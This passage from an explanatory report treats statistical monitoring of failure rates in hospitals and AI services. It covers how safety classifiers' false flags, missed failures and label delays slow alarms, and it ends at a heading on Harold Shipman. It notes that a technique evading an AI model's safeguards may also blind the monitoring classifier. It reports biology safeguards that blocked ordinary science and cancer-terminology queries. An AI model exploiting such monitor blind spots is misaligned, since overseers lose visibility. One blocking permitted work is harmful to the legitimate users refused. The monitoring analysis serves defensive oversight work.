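These figures are close to the best possible, because the ideal chart is designed for the exact pace of the drift. In a chart tuned to detect a doubling, evidence builds up on average only once the rate is 44% above the baseline.

Updating the baseline can hide a gradual increase. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) discuss monitoring English National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. They suggest that the estimate of each trust's normal level can be updated continually from a moving window of past data, which keeps the monitoring chart relevant when medicine or record-keeping changes. But suppose a failure rate rises by 2% a month and the baseline is the average of the previous twelve months. The current rate will always be about 12% above that baseline. After three years the rate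 has doubled, but the chart still shows a 12% increase.

A second chart with a fixed reference can detect a gradual increase that the moving baseline hides by rising with it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe one chart that compares each trust with the national distribution, and another that tests whether a trust is worse than a level considered just tolerable. The national comparison can reveal one trust's decline, but not a decline that all trusts share.

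The fixed reference can also be a ceiling, which suits a system whose normal failure rate varies. Shin and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the rate changes from one observation to the next, as long as it stays below the ceiling. They demonstrated the method by using it to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the team's average points difference had been −1 or worse, and that no game's difference exceeded 80. They set the monitor to allow at least 1,000 games between false alarms on average, and it raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The drawback of a ceiling is that the monitor does not detect deterioration that stays below it.

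### A baseline learned from few failures

The operator usually estimates the baseline failure rate from past failures. With n failures on record, the typical error in this estimate is about 1/√n of the rate. At 100 failures the error is about 10%, so an operator who wants to detect a 10% rise needs a baseline built on many hundreds of failures.

Underestimating the baseline causes more false alarms. If the true baseline in the example service is 10% higher than the operator believes, the doubling chart gives a false alarm every five weeks instead of once a year. If the operator instead overestimates the baseline by 10%, real alarms are delayed, and the chart takes about 71 failures to detect a doubling instead of 55.

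A short baseline can be misleading, as it was in the English campaign against MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection. The government set each trust's targets from its number of bloodstream infections in a single year, 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases the year before, 23 in the baseline year, and 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years. Those later counts were about 70% above the baseline but close to the count from the year before it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend using several periods for the baseline or adjusting the estimate towards the average of comparable institutions.

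An operator with a short record can also guard against a baseline that is too low by using a cautious upper estimate. With 100 failures on record, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 18% above the observed rate. If the observed rate is right, a doubling then looks like a 69% rise, and the doubling chart takes about 93 failures to detect it instead of 55.

Even when a chart is set using the correct average failure rate, it can give too many false alarms if failures cluster. Bourke tested a chart designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate, with one false alarm every 300 failures, on data in which very short and very long waits between failures were both more common than the chart assumes. False alarms came every 98 failures with moderate clustering and every 35 with stronger clustering.

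### Many monitors at once

Large organisations run many charts. The NHS system divided patients into about 1,200 groups at each of 160 trusts, which gave the regulator around 200,000 potential CUSUMs. For all of them together to give no more false alarms than one chart would, each chart's false alarms have to be 200,000 times rarer. This adds ln 200,000, or about 12, to every threshold. If the rate of bad outcomes doubled, about 63 more patients would suffer one before the alarm fired than with the single-chart threshold.

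The regulator accepted some false alerts so that it could use a lower threshold. With so many charts, some would reflect real problems, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues aimed to limit the proportion of false alerts among all alerts, known as the false discovery rate. Keeping it below 10% generally led to a threshold that a chart in its normal state would exceed about one time in a thousand, and the regulator adopted that threshold as a fixed rule. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff checked each one for faults in the data or an unusual mix of patients before contacting the trust, and they pursued 42 of the 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. These checks made the lower threshold workable, but an alarm that automatically suspended a service would need a stricter one.

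Separate charts can also make a small increase easier to detect. If a fault doubles the failure rate for 1% of users, the overall rate rises by only 1%. In the example service, even a chart tuned to that increase would need about 43,000 failures to detect it, of which 430 are excess. If the operator runs 100 charts, each covering 1% of users, the affected group's chart detects the doubling after 55 failures, of which about 27 are excess.

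The charts together still produce one false alarm a year at the same threshold, because each receives only a hundredth of the traffic. The threshold has to rise only when additional charts use the same interactions to track other outcomes or other groupings of users. However, it is hard to choose the groups before anyone knows whom the fault will affect.

### Harmless changes in the inputs

A failure rate can change because the users have changed, even if the system works as well as before. Steiner and colleagues' surgical chart allows for this by scoring each death against the patient's predicted risk. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method for software that makes predictions. Its example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, who are well represented in the training data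 and easier to predict, no alarm is necessary. But the tool may no longer be safe if the hospital sees patients much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children severely ill.

WATCH ranks the error of each new prediction among the errors on a reference set of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. WATCH keeps a running score that tends to grow when some ranks occur more often than others, and an alarm fires when the score passes a threshold. A second monitor examines only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs, so that it compares young patients, for example, mainly with other young patients. If the errors still look unusual after this adjustment, the alarm fires. An alarm without any detected change in the inputs suggests that the relationship between inputs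 and outcomes has changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a US survey of medical spending, shifting the data towards younger and better-educated people after the 500th case. The software's predicted ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard version of the monitor, which reacts to any change in the data, raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. In tests with slightly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard version (an average of 7.3 against 25.4 on handwritten digits, and 12.2 against 34.3 on photographs).

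WATCH took 116 to 190 observations on average, depending on the dataset, to raise an alarm about harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A method that directly tests how often the predicted ranges miss the true value took 537 to 803. The standard version of WATCH, which does not adjust for inputs, was equally fast, so the adjustment does not explain this advantage. The gap is smaller under a looser limit on false alarms, which restricts their average frequency instead of the chance of ever having one. WATCH then took 102 to 156 observations, and the fastest direct method took 111 to 193.

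Adapting to new inputs carries some of the same risk as a moving baseline. With the mildest image corruption, WATCH missed slightly more alarms than the standard version (an average of 6.6 against 5.9 on photographs), but it missed fewer when the corruption was severe. Its false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the reweighting is accurate and the reference set is large. A moderate shift can harm users until WATCH has processed enough new cases to adapt.

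## What if the monitor misses failures or flags harmless cases?

The calculations so far assume that the monitor records every failure and nothing else, which few AI services can achieve. Their operators examine a sample of the traffic, wait for users to complain, or run an automatic classifier that misses some failures and flags some harmless interactions. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, about twice as many occur before the alarm fires. Flags on harmless interactions can be far more damaging, because they obscure the increase that the chart is meant to detect.

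### Sampling and under-reporting

Suppose the monitor examines a random share s of interactions. The failure rate in the sample is the same as in the whole service, so the alarm still fires after N failures in the sample, by which time the service has had about N/s. With a threshold of 4 and a 1% sample, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes 21 failures in the sample and about 2,100 in the service.

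A sample contains fewer ordinary failures per day, so the operator can lower the threshold without getting more false alarms, but this recovers only a little of the loss. In the earlier example, a service with a billion interactions a day and a baseline of 1 in a million needed a threshold of 10.9, and its alarm fired after 57 failures and 41 minutes. A 1% sample has ten million interactions a day, and a threshold of 6.3 gives the same false-alarm interval. The alarm then fires after 39 hours and 33 failures in the sample, or 3,300 in the service.

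The same arithmetic applies if s is the share of failures that users report. If they report one in twenty, 21 reports mean 420 failures. The chart works even if nobody knows s, because it compares current reports with earlier ones. But without s, the operator cannot tell how many people the failures have harmed.

The share of failures that users report can also change. If the failure rate doubles while that share halves, the number of reports stays the same. If press coverage prompts twice as many users to report, the chart shows a doubling in failures that didn't happen. Early reports may also be a poor guide to later ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out this problem for fraud, since some kinds are easier to detect and report than others.

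### How false flags dilute the signal

An automatic classifier can examine every interaction. Let d be the share of failures it flags, and f the share of harmless interactions it flags by mistake. If f is zero, the classifier has the same effect as sampling a share d of interactions, and the alarm fires after N/d failures. A classifier that catches 90% of failures raises the harm before the alarm by only a ninth.

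With false flags, the share of interactions that the classifier flags is about dp0 + f before the change and dp1 + f after it, where p1 is the new failure rate. A chart that counts flags has to detect the difference between these two. Take a baseline of 1 in a million, a tenfold increase, a classifier that catches 90% of failures, and false flags on 1 in 1,000 harmless interactions. A million interactions then produce the following flags:

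| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures | 0.9 | 9 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,000.9 | 1,009 |

The tenfold increase in failures increases flags by 0.81%. By the small-increase law, N ≈ 2h/ε², reaching a threshold of 4 requires about 122,000 flags, which the service produces over about 121 million interactions. At ten failures per million, those interactions include about 1,200 failures, compared with 3 failures to reach the same threshold with perfect labels.

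Part of this gap comes from using the same threshold on two different charts. The chart that counts flags gives a false alarm about once in 1.5 billion interactions, and the chart with perfect labels about once in 14 million. Setting both charts to the same false-alarm rate raises the perfect-label figure from 3 failures to about 6. An exact calculation, which accounts for the floor at zero, lowers the 1,200 to about 920. The gap is still more than a hundredfold after both corrections.

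When false flags far outnumber flagged failures, the general formula is

failures before the alarm ≈ 2hfk / (d²(k − 1)²p0)

When the monitor makes errors, rarer failures take more evidence to detect because the baseline failure rate stays in the denominator instead of canceling out as it does with perfect labels. If the baseline were 1 in 10 million, detecting a tenfold increase would take about 12,000 failures. At a billion interactions a day, that is twelve days, compared with about three hours for a baseline of 1 in a million.

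The number of failures also grows in proportion to f once false flags dominate. The table keeps the other values from the example.

| Harmless interactions flagged | Increase in flags | Failures before the alarm | False flags a day at a billion interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 900% | 3 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 430% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 130 | 100,000 |
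| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1,200 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08% | 12,000 | 10 million |

False flags do little harm as long as they are about as rare as the failures. When they are more common, making the classifier stricter helps even if it then misses many failures. Halving d quadruples the number of failures before the alarm, so a stricter cut-off that halves d is worthwhile if it reduces false flags more than fourfold. If the operator in the example uses a classifier that catches only 45% of failures but flags 1 in 10,000 harmless interactions, the alarm fires after about 500 failures instead of 1,200.

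### Measured rates in AI services

The rates that AI developers published in 2026 are mostly in the lower rows of that table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These figures include any correct flags, so they are upper limits on f. If both systems caught 90% of failures and nearly all their flags were false, a chart counting the flags would need about 610 failures to raise an alarm with the new system and 4,600 with the old one.

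An intermediate version saved compute by using a lightweight first stage that passed only about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage. But a chart that counted first-stage flags would need more than 100,000 failures to raise an alarm.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, tested a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example, detection rates of 78% and 94% would mean about 16,000 and 11,000 failures before the alarm. The true rates may be lower, because the comparison leaves out anything that the stronger classifier also missed.

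The method is meant to find individual cases, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the method runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and does not block anything. Flagging a harmless case therefore takes a reviewer's time but does not interrupt the user.

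Developers partly choose how often a monitor flags harmless cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. It accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger such a switch, and that users complained of false positives within hours. One immunologist triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

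In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. A broad classifier suits a filter that must stop a single dangerous request, but it is a poor source of data for a chart. An operator who wants both a filter and a chart can apply two cut-offs to the same score, a low one for blocking and a high one for counting.

### When the traffic or the classifier changes

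A chart that counts flags also relies on f staying constant. In the example, the tenfold increase in failures adds about 8 flags per million interactions, and so would a rise in false flags from 1,000 to 1,008 per million.

False-flag rates vary far more than this between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, so the safeguards must have stopped more than a third of the questions. At that rate, about 22 extra such questions per million interactions would add as many flags as the tenfold increase in failures. A rise in science questions at the start of a university term could therefore set off the alarm.

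A monitor can look for such changes in the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the distribution of recent scores with a fixed reference. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, and when it used the latest 100 scores, detection took about 40 observations on average. But the reference contained harmless prompts and the changed traffic contained mostly harmful ones, which is a far larger change than 8 flags in a million. On mixed traffic like that of real services, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until the monitor was recalibrated on representative data.

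A fall in d can hide a real increase in failures. If a new way of evading the safeguards raises the failure rate tenfold, and the classifier recognises only 9% of failures instead of 90%, the number of flagged failures stays at 0.9 per million and no chart based on the flags can detect the change. The rise in failures and the fall in d often occur together, because a technique that gets past the model's safeguards may be just as unfamiliar to the classifier. Leong notes that a drop in a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% stays hidden until true labels arrive, which can take days or weeks.

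### Human review of flags

If people read every flagged interaction, judge each one correctly, and count only the confirmed failures, the alarm in the example again fires after about 3 failures. But a billion interactions a day yield a million flags. At one minute per flag, reading them takes nearly 17,000 hours a day, which requires more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

The operator can have reviewers read a random sample of the flags instead of all of them. If they read 10,000 a day, or 1%, the alarm fires after about 320 failures. If they read fewer than about 1 in 400, the chart of confirmed failures triggers the alarm later than the chart of raw flags.

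Reviewers find far more failures by reading flags than by reading random interactions. After the increase, 10,000 flags contain about 90 failures, while 10,000 random interactions contain 0.1 on average. If reviewers read random interactions instead, the alarm would take about a month to fire, and 285,000 failures would occur before it did. But reviewers who read only flags never see the failures that the classifier misses, so they cannot tell whether d has fallen.

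Review also takes time. With 10,000 failures a day, each hour that the flags wait in a queue adds about 400 failures.

Sorting the flags before human review reduces the work. The self-assessments of Zhang, Xia and colleagues include a priority score for human review and one sentence explaining the assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used an AI model to review the chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes.

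That is about nine flags per million chats. With a false-flag rate this low and a classifier that catches 90% of failures, the chart in the example would need only about 15 failures to raise an alarm. The staff who read the flags found that few were serious, but they did not estimate how much the scan missed.

### Combining automatic labels with a few true ones

An operator who has true labels for only a few randomly chosen interactions can use them to correct a larger number of automatic ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a monitor that does this. In their experiments, each step had one case with a true label and fifteen with automatic labels only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the failure rate at each step is

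average of the automatic labels + (true label − automatic label for the same case)

where a label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the automatic labels show 20% of answers to be wrong when the real figure is 30%, the term in brackets averages 10 percentage points and makes up the difference. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the automatic labels are. Poor labels make it noisier, so the monitor multiplies them by a weight that it sets from earlier data, and a weight of zero leaves only the true labels.

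The monitor keeps a lower confidence bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began. The alarm fires when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses, however accurate or inaccurate the automatic labels are. Their experiments mostly used a loose limit of 25%. The monitor averages over the whole record, so a long period of good service delays a later alarm, as it does in the vaccine test.

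One experiment added increasing noise to the images a classifier had to recognise. Another gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 on.

| Task | Average failure rate passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Answering questions | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

The automatic labels shortened the delay by a fifth in the first task and by about an eighth in the second. In the image test, a monitor that used only automatic labels never raised an alarm. Better labels also led to earlier alarms. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest of five language models as the labeller and at about step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

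Automatic labels can also delay the alarm because they widen the range of values each estimate can take, which loosens the confidence bound. Zhang, Cai and colleagues show that the alarm comes sooner only if the labels reduce the noise enough to make up for this.

The gain almost disappears for very rare failures. With the classifier from the earlier example, which has a thousand false flags for every flagged failure, the formula gives the automatic labels a weight of about 0.001 before the increase and 0.01 after it. The labels then reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. The operator has to rely almost entirely on the few true labels, and almost none of those will mark failures. The method suits frequent errors, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, much better than failures that happen once in a million interactions.

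### Outcomes that become known late

Sometimes the true label exists but arrives weeks after the interaction. Cardholders take days or weeks to report fraudulent charges, and Solozobov notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. In the earlier example of a service with a billion interactions and 1,000 ordinary failures a day, the chart detects a doubling after 57 failures. If every label arrived 30 days late, another 60,000 failures would occur during the delay.

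Operators therefore monitor proxies, which are measurements that are available immediately and tend to change when outcomes do. Solozobov tested three proxies (the fraud model's scores, its inputs, and its uncertainty) on a public set of 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days of data and tested the proxies on the next five 30-day periods.

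When Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, the combined proxies detected the change in all five periods. They also did so when some outcomes changed along with the inputs. In a third test, Solozobov kept the inputs the same but relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate. The proxies missed this in all five periods. By the last one, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are correct, had fallen to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without the relabelling.

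The third result was certain in advance, because all three proxies depend only on the inputs and the model, and neither had changed. It shows that such proxies cannot detect changes that leave both the same, but not how often those changes happen. Fraudsters have a reason to cause them, since they try to make their transactions look legitimate.

The successful detections are also less useful than they appear, because the change the proxies detected did no measurable harm. In the first period with noisy inputs, the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise.

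As another proxy, an operator can estimate the final number of frauds from the first few days of reports, using the pace of reporting in earlier months. If customers start to report sooner, the estimate rises even if fraud does not. The operator can also compare two models' decisions, but a change that causes the same errors in both produces no disagreement.

Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the operator can tolerate. When proxies disagree, the operator can also investigate a sample of recent decisions without waiting for customer reports. A card company, for example, could call cardholders to ask whether they made a purchase. The sample has to include transactions that looked normal, because a change that does not affect the inputs will not show up anywhere else.

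## How much harm does the delay between alarm and correction add?

An alarm does not stop the failures. They continue at the raised rate until someone corrects the fault or restricts the service, so the total harm has a second term:

total failures ≈ N + (failure rate after the change × daily traffic × response lag in days)

The response lag is the time from when there is enough evidence until the failures stop. In the service with a billion interactions a day, an alarm with a threshold of 4 fires about 15 minutes after the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 in a million, by which time about 21 failures have occurred. If the operator then takes two days to stop the failures, another 4,000 occur.

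The first term hardly depends on traffic, while the second is proportional to it. The table shows the same doubling with a two-day lag, using the earlier thresholds that give each service one false alarm about every seven months.

| Interactions a day | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 million | 33 | 40 | 73 |
| 100 million | 45 | 400 | 445 |
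| 1 billion | 57 | 4,000 | 4,057 |

In the smallest service, even an instant response would prevent only four failures, so the operator gains more from better detection. In the largest service, little more than 1% of all failures occur before the alarm, and responding one hour sooner prevents 83 failures, which is more than occur before the alarm.

Large increases in failures are quicker to detect than small ones, but they do more harm between alarm and correction. In a service with 1,000 ordinary failures a day and one false alarm a year, a correctly tuned chart detects a 10% rise after about 1,500 failures, and a two-day delay before correction adds 2,200 more failures, of which 200 are excess. The same chart design detects a tenfold rise after 10 failures, but the same delay adds 20,000, of which 18,000 are excess.

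### The parts of the lag

The lag starts once enough failures have happened to trigger the alarm, even if the monitor has not yet received them. The table breaks down a 48-hour lag in the largest service. The hours are invented for illustration, and real ones vary widely.

| Part of the lag | Hours | Failures meanwhile | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes visible | 6 | 500 | a measurement that changes earlier |
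| Reports reach the monitor | 3 | 250 | continuous logging |
| Staff confirm the alarm | 3 | 250 | stronger statistical evidence |
| Engineers find the cause | 12 | 1,000 | records of recent changes |
| Managers decide what to do | 3 | 250 | rules agreed in advance |
| Engineers repair the fault | 15 | 1,250 | an earlier version to return to |
| Testers check the repair | 6 | 500 | automated tests |

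A better statistical test can shorten only the time staff spend confirming the alarm, not the time harm takes to show or the time a repair takes. Slow data can outweigh everything else in the table. If the monitor receives data once a week, the wait for the next delivery delays the alarm by three and a half days on average, and 7,000 failures occur in that time.

Collecting more data to confirm an alarm often adds less harm than further discussion. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 12 failures before the alarm, which this service produces in nine minutes, while three hours of checking by staff adds 250 failures. But a stricter threshold protects only against chance. Staff still have to rule out a broken log, a change in the users, or a classifier that has started to flag more harmless cases.

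### Restricting the service before repairing it

The operator can often stop the failures before anyone knows their cause. In the example, switching off the affected feature as soon as managers decide to act ends the lag after 15 hours and reduces the failures during it from 4,000 to 1,250. If this blocks only 90% of failures, about 275 more occur during the remaining 33 hours of investigation and repair.

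O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that AI developers prepare such restrictions in advance, and drew on incident response in cybersecurity. They describe five kinds:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some or admitting only those on an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far a model can act on its own
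- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model to destroying it

These measures act on different parts of the formula. A cap that halves traffic also halves the failures per day if harmful and harmless use fall by the same proportion. An output filter lowers the failure rate. Blocking users works well if a few people cause most of the failures, as can happen with deliberate misuse, but does little about a fault that affects everyone. Shutdown stops new failures whatever their cause.

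In one of their invented scenarios, a developer raises its limit on prompts per hour after a long period of safe use, and people then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The developer first restores the limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. The restriction stays in place for the several months it then takes to identify the culprits and add safeguards.

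O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation happens before the lag begins. If the developer settles at this stage who has the authority to act, which events trigger a restriction, and what customers can use in the meantime, it can save most of the time that managers would otherwise spend deciding. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop too fast for people to respond.

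An automatic shutdown needs very rare false alarms, and in a busy service this requirement adds little delay. Reducing false alarms from one a year to one a century raises the alarm threshold by 4.6. If the failure rate doubles in the largest service, the higher threshold delays the alarm by about 17 minutes, during which about 24 more failures occur. This calculation assumes that the baseline stays constant for a century, which it will not, so in practice most false shutdowns would come from harmless changes in the data. It is safer to automate a temporary limit on one feature than the withdrawal of a whole model.

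The main argument against quick shutdowns is that they harm customers. A shutdown can break the applications built on a model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. A developer that withdraws its model may also lose business to less cautious competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many others depended on them. As more customers rely on a model, the decision to withdraw it becomes harder and, without a prepared fallback, is likely to take longer. The proposals also work only while the developer controls access to the model, so they don't cover models that anyone can download.

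Parts of this approach have since entered official rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks become unacceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also been able to demand corrective steps from providers and fine them (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

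American states have concentrated on making developers publish their plans. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers incident response, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft of the state's AI safety law, SB 53, described the draft's shutdown provision as a disclosure requirement only. Unlike an earlier bill, the draft did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

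### Gradual release

An operator can limit the harm from a faulty change, such as a new version of a model, by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose that the largest service sends 1% of its traffic to the new version, and the failure rate there doubles. The fault then causes 20 failures a day, so an alarm with a threshold of 4 takes about a day to fire instead of 15 minutes. A two-day lag between alarm and correction adds 40 failures, for a total of about 61, compared with about 4,020 after a full release.

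If the operator randomly picks which users get the new version first, the users still on the old version also provide a current baseline. A change in user behaviour then affects both groups, so it does not look like a fault in the new version.

How much harm a staged release prevents depends on whether the operator stops expanding it when the alarm fires. Suppose a release reaches 1% of traffic on the first day, 10% on the second and all of it from the third, and the alarm fires early on the second day. The fault causes about 420 failures if the operator holds the release at 10% for the two days between the alarm and the correction, and about 2,200 if the release continues on schedule.

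An operator can also work out the size of the first stage from a harm budget. With a budget of 100 failures and a two-day lag, the first stage can receive about 2% of traffic if the worst plausible fault doubles the failure rate. If the fault could raise the rate tenfold, the limit is about 0.5%.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses such a budget to set the size of each stage. The operator chooses how much total harm to accept and what chance of exceeding that limit to tolerate. After each stage, the algorithm compares users of the new version with users of the old one to update its estimate of the harm per user and the uncertainty around it. It uses both to estimate how much of the budget remains.

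The algorithm then chooses the largest next stage that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share of the tolerance. If an overall tolerance of 5% is divided equally among ten stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%. If no size is safe enough, nobody receives the new version in that stage. If the results are good, the release grows until half of the users have the new version, which is the most informative split for comparing the two versions.

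Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, running each experiment 5,000 times. With four kinds of outcome data, the releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, within the 5% tolerance. In a fifth experiment, the effect of the new version grew worse with each stage. The algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance there because it sizes each stage from the results of earlier ones, so it kept underestimating the harm to come.

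They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from the summary statistics for each stage. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a specific budget, but it roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it reserved most of its budget for the later stages. Li and colleagues suggest that their method could therefore reveal the budget and tolerance implied by a past release.

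The simulations provide little evidence about rare failures, because their yes-or-no outcomes occurred in 58% of cases with one version and 42% with the other. If failures occur once in a million interactions, a stage with a few hundred users will almost certainly contain none. An algorithm that estimated the harm and its variability from that stage's results alone would estimate both as zero and expand the release as fast as it could. The operator would have to set cautious values for both beforehand and make the early stages much larger.

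Gradual release also fails if the first users are not the people who will cause or suffer the failures. One example of a staged release in the EU code is giving access to vetted users. Vetting keeps out many of the people who would misuse a model, so such a first stage may reveal ordinary errors but almost no misuse, however long it lasts. A random sample of users avoids this bias, but it may include too few people from a small group to reveal a fault that affects only that group.

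Harm can also take longer to appear than the release takes to finish. Li and colleagues mention that Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day release schedule. If a harm took 30 days to show, the first evidence would arrive 23 days after the release had reached everyone. In the largest service, a doubled failure rate would cause 46,000 failures in those 23 days, before any reached the monitor.

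Some faults reach all users at once because they do not come from a release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people may find new ways to extend a model long after its launch, for example by connecting it to other tools. The operator then cannot limit the fault to a small first group of users, so only a faster response can reduce the harm during the lag.

### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

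The law already sets deadlines after a serious incident, but mostly for reporting to the authorities. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

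California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text on CounselStack gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter general deadline.

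| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
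| Illinois | critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

New York's frontier AI law follows the same template as the California and Illinois laws and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. KPMG (2026) notes that state AI laws may still face challenges or give way to federal policy.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the main requirements for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission has published draft guidance on Article 73 but no final version.

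A developer can meet all these reporting deadlines while the failures continue. In the example with 2,000 failures a day, 30,000 would occur in 15 days and 6,000 in 72 hours. California's deadline starts only when the incident is discovered, and the deadline under the EU code starts only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so any time the harm takes to become visible adds to the delay.

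Most failures that a chart counts would never lead to a report, because these rules concern severe events. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that even for serious incidents, California still has to make sure the government receives enough information.

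Reports can shorten the lag indirectly, by giving a regulator grounds to intervene or by warning other developers of the same fault. The July 2026 amendments strengthen regulatory intervention for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the AI Office can inspect such a company's premises and impose periodic penalty payments, which make delay expensive. The EU code asks for an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, but it sets no deadline for resolving the incident.

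## How many failures came before action in real cases?

The calculations need two numbers: how many failures occurred before the evidence was sufficient, and how many occurred between then and the correction. Few real cases have both. In most cases nobody was running a CUSUM, so the first number has to be reconstructed. The second is easier to find because investigators and companies usually record when they acted.

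### Harold Shipman

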